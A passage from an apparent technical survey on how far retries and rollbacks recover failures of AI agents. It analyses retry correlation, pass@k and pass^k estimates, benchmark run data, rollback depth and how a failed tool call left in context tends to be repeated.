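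A slow curve alone doesn't prove that θ varies between problems. Levi fits the data about as well at large k with a second model, in which attempts at the same problem depend on one another and each counts for less than the one before. Repeating whole batches of attempts at the same problems can distinguish the two explanations. Bay and Yearick did this with data from a small Llama model that answered 500 mathematics problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. Differences between problems accounted for a correlation of 0.40, and changes in a problem's success rate between sessions added only about 0.0007. For this model and these problems, θ was therefore nearly constant for each problem, but it could vary more for an agent whose outside services change between sessions.

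A power law also requires enough states where θ is close to 0. If θ is at least some value a > 0 in every state, the chance that k attempts all fail is at most (1 − a)^k, so the average falls exponentially. The guarantee in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* relies on a similar bound. It assumes that from every correct starting point, the verifier rejects an attempt with probability at most some fixed q, so it rejects all R attempts with probability at most q^R. An average success rate of 0.9 does not imply such a bound, because nearly every attempt could still fail in some states.

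### States where no attempt can succeed

The miss rate levels off above zero if some states have θ = 0. This happens, for instance, when the checkpoint has lost a file the task needs or the task is beyond the model. If a share π₀ of states have θ = 0, pass@k can't rise above 1 − π₀ however many attempts the system makes. Levi's formula allows for this with an extra factor that caps pass@k below 1.

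The values of s and ρ do not determine whether there is such a floor. The three distributions below all have s = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, so they give the same success rate on the first retry.

| Distribution of θ | First retry succeeds | Second retry succeeds if the first failed | All ten attempts fail | Fifty-step chain with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% of states at 0.45, the rest at 1 | 45% | 45% | 0.05% | Always finishes |
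| Beta(0.9, 0.1) | 45% | 30% | 1.3% | Always finishes |
| 5% of states at 0, the rest at 0.95 | 45% | 4% | 5.3% | Finishes 7% of the time |

With the last distribution, nearly all the benefit comes from the first retry. A chain that finishes 6% of the time with one retry per step gains only about one percentage point from unlimited retries.

A θ of zero is hard to distinguish from a very small one. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, 19 of the 280 chains remained unfinished after eight attempts by each of the ten models. Even 80 failures on a chain are compatible with a small positive θ. If every model had a 1% chance of completing a given chain, all 80 attempts would still fail about 45% of the time. The failures only make an average success rate much above 4% unlikely for any one of these chains. For a system limited to five attempts, a 1% chance per attempt is nearly as bad as none.

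### The effective number of attempts

The retry correlation also appears in a formula from survey statistics, where it answers a question about measurement. Suppose someone wants to estimate an agent's average success rate and makes n attempts from one randomly chosen state. Let K be the number of successes. Its variance is the sum of n variances of s(1 − s) each and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs(1 − s) each:

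Var(K) = n s(1 − s) [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The estimate is K/n, so its variance is s(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. An estimate from m independent attempts has variance s(1 − s)/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This m is the effective number of attempts, and it approaches 1/ρ as n grows. At ρ = 0.5, ten attempts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than two. Pollsters face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, because household members tend to resemble each other. More attempts from one state give a more precise estimate of that state's θ but no information about the other states.

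Bay and Yearick apply the formula to benchmarks. With 100 tasks, 256 attempts per task and ρ = 0.5, a benchmark's 25,600 results estimate the average success rate about as well as 200 independent attempts would. A confidence interval that treats all the results as independent is about eleven times too narrow. Money for extra attempts would be better spent on adding tasks.

The limit 1/ρ concerns the variance of an average. A system that retries needs only one success, so an agent with ρ = 0.5 can do better than it would with two independent attempts. Bay and Yearick warn against confusing this limit with a limit on retrying. In one of their examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered a set of competition mathematics problems correctly 27% of the time, with a correlation of 0.48 between attempts at the same problem. For estimating the average, 10,000 attempts per problem gave about as much information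 as two independent ones. Two independent attempts at 27% would solve fewer than half of the problems, but for 98% of them, at least one of the 10,000 attempts was correct.

*UpSkill* (2026), which presents a way to train models to give more varied answers, uses the formula in this setting. It replaces the k attempts in pass@k with an effective number, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), but calls the adjustment heuristic and crude, and uses it only to argue that variety among attempts matters. Used as a forecast of the chance that all attempts fail, it can be too high or too low. At s = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, putting the effective number into the formula for independent attempts gives a 1.5% chance that ten attempts all fail. The three distributions with that average and correlation give 0.05%, 1.3% and 5.3%. With unlimited attempts, the heuristic gives a 1% chance that all fail, but the true chance is zero for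 the first two distributions and 5.3% for the third.

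## What pass@k and pass^k say about recovery, and what measured runs show

An operator cannot observe θ for any single state, but repeated runs of the same tasks show how much it varies. Two common benchmark scores are enough to calculate the share of failures that a retry recovers. In recent data, that share is well below what it would be if attempts were independent, and it differs widely between models with similar average success rates.

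### Two scores for repeated attempts

The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with latent success rate θ, these are 1 − (1 − θ)^k and θ^k. A benchmark averages them over its tasks:

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − θ)^k]

pass^k = E[θ^k]

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the average success rate s. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Chen and colleagues popularized pass@k in 2021 with a study of models that write code, where a program can test many attempts and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, where every conversation has to go right.

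To estimate both scores, evaluators run each task n times and count the successes, c. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The standard estimates for one task are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(n, k)

The fraction in the pass@k estimate is the share of groups of k runs that contain no success. The pass^k estimate is the share of groups in which every run succeeded. Suppose the billing agent attempts a task five times and succeeds twice. Its runs form ten pairs. Three pairs contain no success, so its pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. One pair contains two successes, so its pass^2 is 1/10 = 0.1.

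These estimates are unbiased, so they average out to the true values over many repetitions of the experiment. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares the pass^k estimate with a simpler one that puts the observed success rate c/n in place of θ. For the billing agent, this gives 0.4² = 0.16 instead of 0.1. The simpler estimate is too high on average because it can count the same successful run twice. It also inflates the retry correlation from ρ to about ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. With three runs per task, uncorrelated attempts would appear to have a correlation of 0.33.

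An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. If a task's θ is 0.8, its true pass^3 is 0.512, but an estimate from three runs can only be 0 or 1. Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula gives a standard error of 0.50 with three runs and 0.17 with twenty. Averaging over hundreds of tasks reduces the noise a good deal, but scores for small groups of tasks remain unreliable.

### The share of failures that retries recover

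If at least one of k attempts succeeds, then either the first attempt succeeded, or it failed and one of the k − 1 retries succeeded. The second case therefore has probability pass@k − pass@1. The first attempt fails with probability 1 − pass@1, so

recovery probability within k − 1 retries = (pass@k − pass@1)/(1 − pass@1).

This holds for any distribution of θ, as long as the retries are clean restarts. It lets readers calculate recovery from published scores, even when nobody set out to measure it.

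Applis, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared their coding agent, USEagent, with an established one, OpenHands, in *Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer*. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times on each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. They give pass@1 and pass@5 for two of the agents, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2. Each ran in a different scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. DeepSWE-preview used R2E-Gym, the scaffold it was trained in, and Devstral-2 used a minimal one called nano-agent.

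| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | Failures recovered within four retries | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 44.1% | 24% | 71% |
| USEagent | 33.2% | 49.5% | 24% | 80% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 28% | 81% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 35% | 98% |

If retries were independent, a single retry would recover a share of failures equal to pass@1. In every row, four actual retries recovered less than that. Devstral-2 had the highest pass@1 and the largest gap, because it kept failing most of the tasks it had failed once.

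An earlier paper that argued for repeated attempts, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), shows the same pattern. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct had up to 250 attempts at each bug report in SWE-bench Lite. The share of reports with at least one successful attempt rose from 15.9% after one attempt to 56% after 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But the 249 retries recovered only 48% of first-attempt failures. If the attempts had been independent, almost no reports would have remained unsolved.

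### Greater consistency leaves less to recover

Two attempts each succeed with probability s. Adding the two probabilities counts the case where both succeed twice, so

pass@2 = 2s − pass^2.

At a fixed average success rate, each percentage point added to pass^2 therefore takes one away from pass@2. The chance that the first retry succeeds after a failure is

(pass@2 − s)/(1 − s) = (s − pass^2)/(1 − s).

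The retry correlation follows from the same two scores. Since pass^2 is E[θ²], which equals s² + Var(θ),

ρ = (pass^2 − s²)/(s(1 − s)).

Putting this into the formula for the first retry gives s(1 − ρ), as before.

Suppose three agents each attempt ten tasks, and each succeeds half the time on average. The first agent always solves the same five tasks and never solves the others. The second has an even chance of solving each task. The third always solves three tasks, never solves another three, and has an even chance of solving each of the remaining four.

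| Agent's success rates on the ten tasks | pass^2 | pass@2 | ρ | First retry succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 1, five at 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0% |
| Ten at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 50% |
| Three at 1, three at 0, four at 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 20% |

With the third agent, five of the ten first attempts fail on average. Three of these failures are on tasks the agent never solves, and two are on tasks where a retry has a 50% chance of success. A retry therefore recovers one of the five failures on average.

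Which agent is better depends on what the operator can do. With the first agent, the operator can learn which five tasks to hand over and rely on the results. The second is better if a test can recognise a correct result and further attempts use few resources. This comparison holds only when both agents have the same average success rate, because an agent that improves at every task raises both its pass^2 and its pass@2.

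### Twenty runs on 507 business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set of repeated agent runs. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, contains 507 tasks from online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated user and calls tools that change records, for example to refund an order. An attempt passes if the final database exactly matches the required one, and in 30 tasks the agent's last message must also meet certain conditions. Eighteen models attempted each task twenty times, starting from the same records and opening request each time.

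The table shows six of the models. The last two columns are calculations from the published scores and counts.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved all 20 times | Failures recovered within 19 retries | Upper limit for the first retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 106 | 241 | 38% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 45 | 128 | 74% | 48% |
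| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 67 | 82 | 65% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 147 | 231 | 30% | 16% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 31 | 68 | 86% | 49% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 54 | 38 | 78% | 44% |

With independent attempts, nineteen retries would recover practically every failure for all six models.

Li and colleagues do not report pass^2, so the exact chance that the first retry succeeds is unknown, but their counts give an upper bound. GPT-6 Astra fails about 211 tasks in an average run. Of these, 147 are tasks that it never solved in twenty runs, so a retry would not have helped. The other 64 failures come from 129 tasks that it solved in some runs but not others, with an average success rate of half. A retry would help most if each of these tasks had ten successes. After a failed run, ten of the other nineteen runs would then have succeeded, so a retry would recover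 about 34 of the 64 failures. That is 16% of all 211, compared with the 58% that independence predicts. The retry correlation for GPT-6 Astra is therefore at least 0.72 on these tasks. By the same calculation, it is at least 0.64 for Claude Opus 5.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, but nineteen retries recover 30% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 86% of Kimi-K3's. Stronger models don't all share GPT-6 Astra's low recovery rate. GPT-5.4 is within about a point of Claude Opus 5 on pass@1 but recovers about twice as large a share of its failures.

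Impossible tasks explain little of this. Kimi-K3 failed all twenty attempts on only 31 tasks, so it solved at least 116 of the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved. Some of those 31 may also be solvable, since a model with a θ = 0.1 chance of success on each attempt still fails all twenty 12% of the time.

The test setup affects these figures. The software resends a request to a model up to five times if the server returns one of three temporary error codes, which keeps many transient failures out of the count. A system without these resends would have more failures that a plain retry can fix. Other technical errors count as failures. The simulated user also words its replies a little differently each time, so the attempts vary more than retries from an exactly restored state would, which would tend to lower the measured correlation.

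The published pass^20 scores use the simpler estimate, so they tend to overstate consistency. Kimi-K3's published score is 17.6%, but the model solved only 68 of the 507 tasks (13.4%) all twenty times.

Milletarì and Kundu used the same benchmark to compare Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on tasks of this kind. Training raised pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8% but did not change pass@5 or pass@20 by a statistically significant amount, which suggests the model mainly became more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. If pass@20 stays the same while pass@1 rises, retries recover a smaller share of the remaining failures. The trained model is still better because it needs fewer retries.

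### Estimating recovery from pass^3

Many benchmarks report pass@1 and pass^3 but not pass@2 or pass^2. These scores still limit what the first retry can do. Requiring a further success lowers pass^k by E[θ^k(1 − θ)], and this amount shrinks as k grows. The drop from pass@1 to pass^2 is therefore at least half of the whole drop from pass@1 to pass^3, and it cannot be more than the whole. Dividing by 1 − s shows that the chance that the first retry succeeds lies between

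(s − pass^3)/(2(1 − s)) and (s − pass^3)/(1 − s).

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports these two scores for coding agents on 284 tasks, which involve answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, or reorganising code without changing what it does. Each agent attempted every task three times. The agents in the table ran in their own companies' software.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass^3 | First retry succeeds | Prediction if attempts were independent |
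|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% | 13–25% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% | 11–22% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% | 13–25% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 25.2% | 13.9% | 8–15% | 25% |

The ranges do not include sampling error. With 284 tasks, a pass^3 of 29.2% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. A language model also graded part of each attempt, and its mistakes could differ between attempts even when the agent's work was equally good. That would make the attempts look less correlated than they were.

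In one of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to add a function to k6, a program for testing how servers perform under load. The instructions said that a second call with the same input must return the stored result of the first. Sonnet's code instead ran everything again on each call, and the same hidden test failed in all three attempts. Sonnet also left the old functions in place, although the instructions said to remove them.

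*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found an even stronger tendency to repeat failures in data analysis. It tested 13 models on 97 tasks from industrial quality control, with three attempts each. At certain points, the agent has to check whether the next analysis is valid and change course if it is not. For example, measuring how well a factory process meets its specifications means little if the process is unstable.

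Across the models, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37%, so every model failed at least 63% of the tasks three times in a row. If attempts were independent and every task had the same success rate, a pass@3 of 37% would imply a success rate of about 14% per attempt and a pass^3 of only 0.3%. But the lowest pass^3 was 10%, so each model solved some tasks every time, though it failed many more every time.

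In 18 of the tasks, the right response to a failed check is to switch to another analysis. Eleven of the 13 models solved none of these tasks three times out of three. The models followed the correct route in only 6 of 234 first attempts, so models that succeed two times in three cannot generally explain this result. In 216 of those attempts, they calculated how well the process met specifications even though it was unstable.

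For at least one model, part of the cause was in the instructions, which stay the same after a restart. Peng and colleagues tried a version that said justified stopping would count as completing the task and invalid work would earn no credit. GPT-6 Astra then acted correctly in 79% of the cases where a check had failed, up from 23%. But it correctly continued in 67% of the cases where the check had passed, down from 82%. Most of the other models changed far less, so the original wording cannot be the whole explanation.

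### What run-to-run swings reveal about correlation

A benchmark score changes from one run to the next, and the size of the changes is another way to estimate ρ. On a fixed set of N tasks, the score of a single run has variance E[θ(1 − θ)]/N. The derivation for the first retry showed that E[θ(1 − θ)] equals s(1 − s)(1 − ρ), so

variance of a run's score = s(1 − s)(1 − ρ)/N.

If ρ is 1, every task always passes or always fails, and the score never changes. If ρ is 0, the score varies as much as the share of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability s.

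Bjarnason and colleagues provide the data for this calculation. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two sampling temperatures, for a total of twelve configurations and 60,000 attempts. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had an average score of 34.4%. If its attempts had been uncorrelated, the standard deviation of its scores would have been 2.1 percentage points, but the observed value was 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.5. Ten benchmark runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation of a single configuration precisely, but averaging the results for all twelve also gives a ρ of about 0.5. The true value could be higher, because a disturbance that affects a whole run, such as an overloaded server, would increase the standard deviation and lower the estimate of ρ.

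Bay and Yearick found similar correlations, 0.40 and 0.48, for mathematics problems. In the second case, the average success rate was 27%, but the first retry after a failure would succeed only about 14% of the time. Since 10,000 attempts were enough to solve nearly all of those problems, a low chance of success on the first retry does not mean that a task is unsolvable.

Scores varied between runs even in the six configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues ran at a temperature of zero, where a model should repeat itself exactly. They varied because rounding differences, which depend partly on how a server groups requests, can change which token is most likely. The study's largest gain from extra attempts, 24.9 percentage points between pass@1 and pass@5, came from Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. Its four retries recovered 39% of failures.

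A small difference can decide whether an attempt succeeds. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, loops over the pages of a long list. The first 93 tokens were identical in both runs. Starting at the 94th, the model wrote in one run that it would search for the relevant class, and in the other that it would check the source code. In the first run, it searched a single file and later inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

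Such differences are common. Runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at a temperature of 1 typically diverged at the fifth token, so nearly every pair of attempts differs in wording and probably in some actions. Yet attempts at the same task still tend to pass or fail together, so the number of different action sequences an agent produces is a poor guide to how much a retry will help.

### Task mix, detection and restarts partway through

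The retry correlation depends on both the model and the set of tasks. If an agent has an even chance of solving each of ten tasks, ρ is 0 and the first retry succeeds half the time. Adding ten tasks that the same agent always solves and ten that it never solves doesn't change its chances on the original ten. The average success rate is still one half, but ρ rises to 0.67 and the first retry succeeds only 17% of the time.

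Real benchmarks mix tasks in this way. On Thinkingbox, Grok-4.3 passed 44% of attempts at retail tasks but only 2% to 15% in the other four areas. Even if all tasks within an area were equally hard for the model, the differences between areas would produce a correlation of about 0.19. An operator who only handles retail orders should therefore calculate s and ρ from the retail tasks rather than the whole benchmark.

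The recovery formula also assumes that the system can tell whether each attempt succeeded. Benchmarks can do this because they have the required result to check against. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by twelve models to see which failures could be detected without that result. In 67% of them, the agent had changed some records, ended the conversation normally and received no error message from its last tool call. A system that retried only after an error or an unfinished conversation would have accepted all of these.

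Almost all the available data also comes from restarting whole tasks, whereas a rollback often returns an agent to a point partway through. A retry after a rollback can be more or less likely to succeed than a restart. A rollback to just before a command that timed out keeps the earlier correct work, so the retry may be very likely to succeed, while a restart would have to get every earlier step right again. But a rollback can also bring back a bad decision, just as restoring a damaged checkpoint in ordinary software brings back the damage. In the Django example, a checkpoint taken after the first run's search would have restored that narrower search and its results.

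## What the next attempt inherits: rollback depth and the record of failure

Restarting the whole task discards everything the failed run did. A partial rollback keeps some of it, and an agent that carries on after an error keeps all of it. The next attempt may inherit useful work, the mistake that caused the failure, or both.

### Later checkpoints raise the correlation

Suppose the software saves a checkpoint after step 5 and another after step 20 of every run. Let θ₅ and θ₂₀ be the latent success rates of the two saved states. From the state at step 5, the run could reach many different states at step 20, and θ₅ is the average of θ₂₀ over all of them. The law of total variance then gives

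Var(θ₂₀) = Var(θ₅) + E[Var(θ₂₀ | state at step 5)].

The last term is the extra spread that steps 6 to 20 create, and it can't be negative. The average success rate s is the same at both depths, so the retry correlation, Var(θ)/(s(1 − s)), is at least as high at step 20 as at step 5. The correlation is lowest for attempts that share only the task.

The first retry after a failure succeeds with probability s(1 − ρ), so moving the checkpoint later never raises this probability on average. This holds if the rollback restores the state exactly, a retry has as many steps left as the first attempt had at that point, and the software returns to the same step regardless of what went wrong. A late checkpoint can still be better because it saves work, or because something in the failed run shows that the early steps were sound.

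Suppose the billing agent reads the rounding instruction correctly half the time. After a correct reading, the rest of the work succeeds with probability 0.9, and after a wrong one it always fails. Out of 100 runs, 45 succeed and 55 fail, and only 5 of the failed runs started from the correct reading. A retry from a checkpoint after the reading therefore succeeds with probability 5/55 × 0.9, or about 8%, while a retry from the start succeeds 45% of the time. Further retries from that checkpoint add almost nothing, because 50 of the 55 saved states can never lead to success.

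If a person has confirmed the agent's reading of the instruction, the late checkpoint is better. A retry from there succeeds 90% of the time, while a restart succeeds 45% of the time because the agent may now misread the instruction. The two are equally likely to succeed when the reading has a 50% chance of being correct. In this example, learning only that the run failed lowers that chance from 50% to 9%. A server timeout that is equally likely under either reading leaves it at 50%, so both retries succeed 45% of the time, and the late one repeats less work.

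*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) gives a formula for the compute saved by branching. If the shared part of a run takes C_p compute and the rest takes C_c, then K complete runs take K(C_p + C_c), while K runs that branch from one shared part take C_p + K·C_c. A late retry reuses the shared part, so it takes only C_c, while a restart takes C_p + C_c. In the billing example, the first late retry gives more successes per unit of compute than a restart only if the shared part makes up more than 82% of a run's compute.

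### Branching real runs partway through

*Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which presents a training method, reports how often extra attempts that branch off from a run succeed after the main run has failed. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, 38% of main runs succeeded, but when the main run failed, at least one branch succeeded in only 5% of cases. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, main runs succeeded 45% to 48% of the time, and at least one branch succeeded after 14% to 21% of failures. In both settings, one independent attempt would have recovered more failures. In mathematics, branches recovered 43% of failures, about as many as one independent attempt would have.

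*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured where in a run the chance of success disappears, which the figures above don't show. The model Qwen3.6-27B attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each, with at most 100 steps per run. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. The researchers studied failed runs from the 21 tasks it solved two to six times.

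For each failed run, they rebuilt the files and programs as they had been after a given step, gave the model the conversation up to that point, and let it continue with a new random seed. They did this eight times at every fifth step early on and every tenth step later, then added more continuations where the success rate fell sharply. They dropped about a quarter of the runs they tried to rebuild because the rebuilt state did not match the original. The 47 failed runs in the final study required 15,576 continuations.

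The largest drop in the success rate typically came 28% of the way through the run. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the model searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong class. Nine of 32 continuations from before that step succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it. All 47 runs eventually reached a point from which the success rate stayed very low, with a statistical upper limit of 15%. This point typically came six steps after the largest drop, so checkpoints near the end of a failed run were almost useless.

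In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. Shen and colleagues read four of the runs closely and found that the decisive step was usually the agent's adoption of a wrong diagnosis. At that point the files are often unchanged and the mistake exists only in the conversation. A rollback that restores the files but keeps the conversation would leave the mistake in place.

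There is often no single best step to return to, either. In 30 of the 47 runs, no one step accounted for half of the total decline. Part of the decline also comes from the step limit, because continuations from later steps had fewer steps left. When the researchers gave continuations of ten runs the full 100 steps, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its original location in only six runs.

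Shen and colleagues also tested restarts in new runs. For 30 of the failed runs, they found the first step at which starting over with the remaining steps had an estimated chance of success at least ten percentage points higher than continuing. This was step 7 on average. They then ran 240 fresh attempts with only the remaining steps, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The 26% may be somewhat too low because the same noisy estimates determined where to restart. They calculated that a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, would gain less from restarts because its fresh attempts also seldom succeeded.

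Measuring one run this way takes about 331 continuations, far too many for a live system. Having another model read the log and mark the first mistake needs less computation. When four OpenAI models did this, the success rate did not drop at 64 of the 95 marked steps tested. Restarting at the marked steps would lower overall success by an estimated three to eight percentage points. Part of the loss would come from successful runs, because the two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, marked a mistake in eight out of ten of them.

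Other systems use different signals to choose the rollback depth. The method in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) returns to the step where the model was least certain and tries an action the model had considered but not taken. This could miss a step where the model was confident but wrong. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares failed and successful runs of the same web task and finds the last state they share. For most of the agents, the most common error was opening the wrong item's page. This comparison needs a run that has already succeeded, so it is more useful for finding common weaknesses than for rescuing a task in progress.

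### Yang's model of a contaminated context

Rolling an agent's conversation back to an earlier point also removes the record of what happened after it. If the agent instead retries with the failed attempt still in its context, that record may change its chance of success.

In Yang's model, the success probability falls from p₀ on the first attempt to p₁ on all later ones. Yang derives both from the error rate per tool call, which rises from ε₀ to ε₁ once the context contains a failure. If a task needs T calls that must all succeed, then p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. For three attempts, the formula from the first section simplifies to

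1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)².

Yang fits the formula to results from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. With p₀ = 0.761, the formula gives 0.812 if p₁ = 0.113. If each task takes eight calls, the error rate per call rises from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on retries, about a sevenfold increase.

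The close match is not evidence for the model. Yang had one free parameter, p₁, and one number left to explain, so any three-attempt score between 76.1% and 98.6% would have matched equally well. The sevenfold increase also depends on the assumed number of calls; with one call per task, the same two scores give a 3.7-fold increase.

Differences in task difficulty can produce the same scores without contamination. Suppose Verdent could never solve 19% of the tasks and solved each of the others 94% of the time, with a clean restart before every attempt. It would score 76.1% on one attempt and 81.2% within three. A beta distribution of success rates also fits both scores, with a retry correlation of about 0.81. That is higher than the roughly 0.5 found for open coding agents on the same benchmark, so some contamination is possible. However, GPT-6 Astra's correlation on business tasks was at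 least 0.72 even with fresh restarts.

Yang accepts the difficulty explanation for two other agents, USEagent and OpenHands. Their retries started fresh, yet assuming independence still overstated their five-attempt scores by about 35 percentage points. Nothing in Verdent's scores shows that its smaller gap of 17 points has a different cause.

It's also unclear whether Verdent kept its context between attempts. Yang's paper describes the attempts as sharing a context. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* mentions only "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and does not describe what the agent kept. It compares the procedure to developers who experiment through trials and rollbacks, which could mean that each attempt started over.

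Clearing the context before each retry would test Yang's model. Verdent's three-attempt score would rise from 81.2% to 98.6% if contamination caused the whole gap, and would not change if difficulty did. None of the coding agents with fresh restarts came close to the scores expected if attempts were independent, so an increase to 98.6% seems unlikely.

The formula follows from the model's assumptions, but some of the paper's other results contain errors. Yang defines a = −log(1 − p₀) and b = −log(1 − p₁). Since p₁ is lower than p₀, b must be smaller than a, but the paper states that it is larger. One theorem gives 1 − a/b as the minimum number of extra attempts needed because of contamination. This minimum is always negative (about −11 for Verdent), so the theorem doesn't show that contamination makes any extra attempts necessary.

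The proof that clean restarts are better assumes p₁ > p₀, which contradicts the model. With the inequality corrected, the conclusion follows, but only because the model assumes that a failed attempt left in the context lowers the success rate and that clearing it restores the original rate. The paper's formula for the best number of calls per attempt is wrong because it optimizes an expression other than the chance of failure. Within the model, a fixed budget of calls is always more likely to produce a success when attempts are shorter, since each is more likely to succeed and the budget allows more of them.

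### How a failed call invites its own repetition

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, a partly completed task in a simulated office. He compared the probability of a particular wrong tool call before and after the context recorded that the call had failed. The record made the call more likely in all six models, although it was meant to discourage it. On average, it multiplied the probability of each token in the call by about 2.8. Measured against three alternatives, the wrong call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

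The record contains both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure. For a wrong call c, the change in log-probability splits into two parts:

- copying = log P(c | call and neutral reply) − log P(c | no record)
- meaning = log P(c | call and error message) − log P(c | call and neutral reply)

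Across the six models, copying accounted for 14.5 of the total change of 17.4, or 83%, and the error message accounted for the rest. The error message's part should have been negative but was slightly positive, possibly because the message named the tool and the argument again. In a second test, in which three of the models repaired small Python programs, error messages made the wrong program slightly less likely, but copying far outweighed this effect.

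The effect on the models' output varied a lot. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases with the record in context and in none without it. The three SmolLM2 models did so in 27% to 43% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did. The increase in log-probability was smaller in larger models of the same family, mainly because they copied less. Gumaan declines to extrapolate this trend to much larger models.

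Neither a longer error message with a hint about the correct argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls had a clear effect on the tendency to repeat a failed call. A second failure of the same call increased that tendency. Replacing the call in the record with a short description of what went wrong removed most of it, and a bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked about as well, so the benefit came mainly from removing the text of the call.

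Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks on its own with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. He tested six ways of handling a failed call. In two of them, the software blocked the model from writing the exact text of a call that had already failed.

| After a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
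|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keep both and add "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replace the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Delete the failed step (clean restart of the step) | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Keep both and block exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Use a description and block exact repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed step caused the most repetition because it restored the context that had produced the wrong call. Greedy decoding then produced the same call again, so the retry correlation was 1. The first failure in a run can't count as a repeat, so if a run fails in the same way from the second step to the sixth, four of its five failures are repeats, a rate of 80%. The observed rate is therefore close to what we would expect if nearly every failure continued until the steps ran out.

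None of the methods that clearly reduced repetition led the model to solve more tasks. When the software blocked a call, the model sometimes wrote a useless variant. In one run, it repeated the wrong call with parts of the error message added as an extra argument. In 18% of all actions, it wrote ordinary prose where the software expected a call, and no change to the failure record would fix that.

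The "do not repeat" instruction raised the share of tasks solved, though its effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. The gain was only four tasks out of 24, and the drop from 42% to 33% with a clean restart was only two. The repetition figures are more convincing, but they come from one very small model running on a laptop processor, where greedy decoding is close to fully repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs on ordinary model servers differ even at temperature zero, and many agents use higher temperatures. A clean restart would cause less exact repetition in those systems, although the model might still make the same mistake in different words.

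### Wrong attempts in the context of larger models

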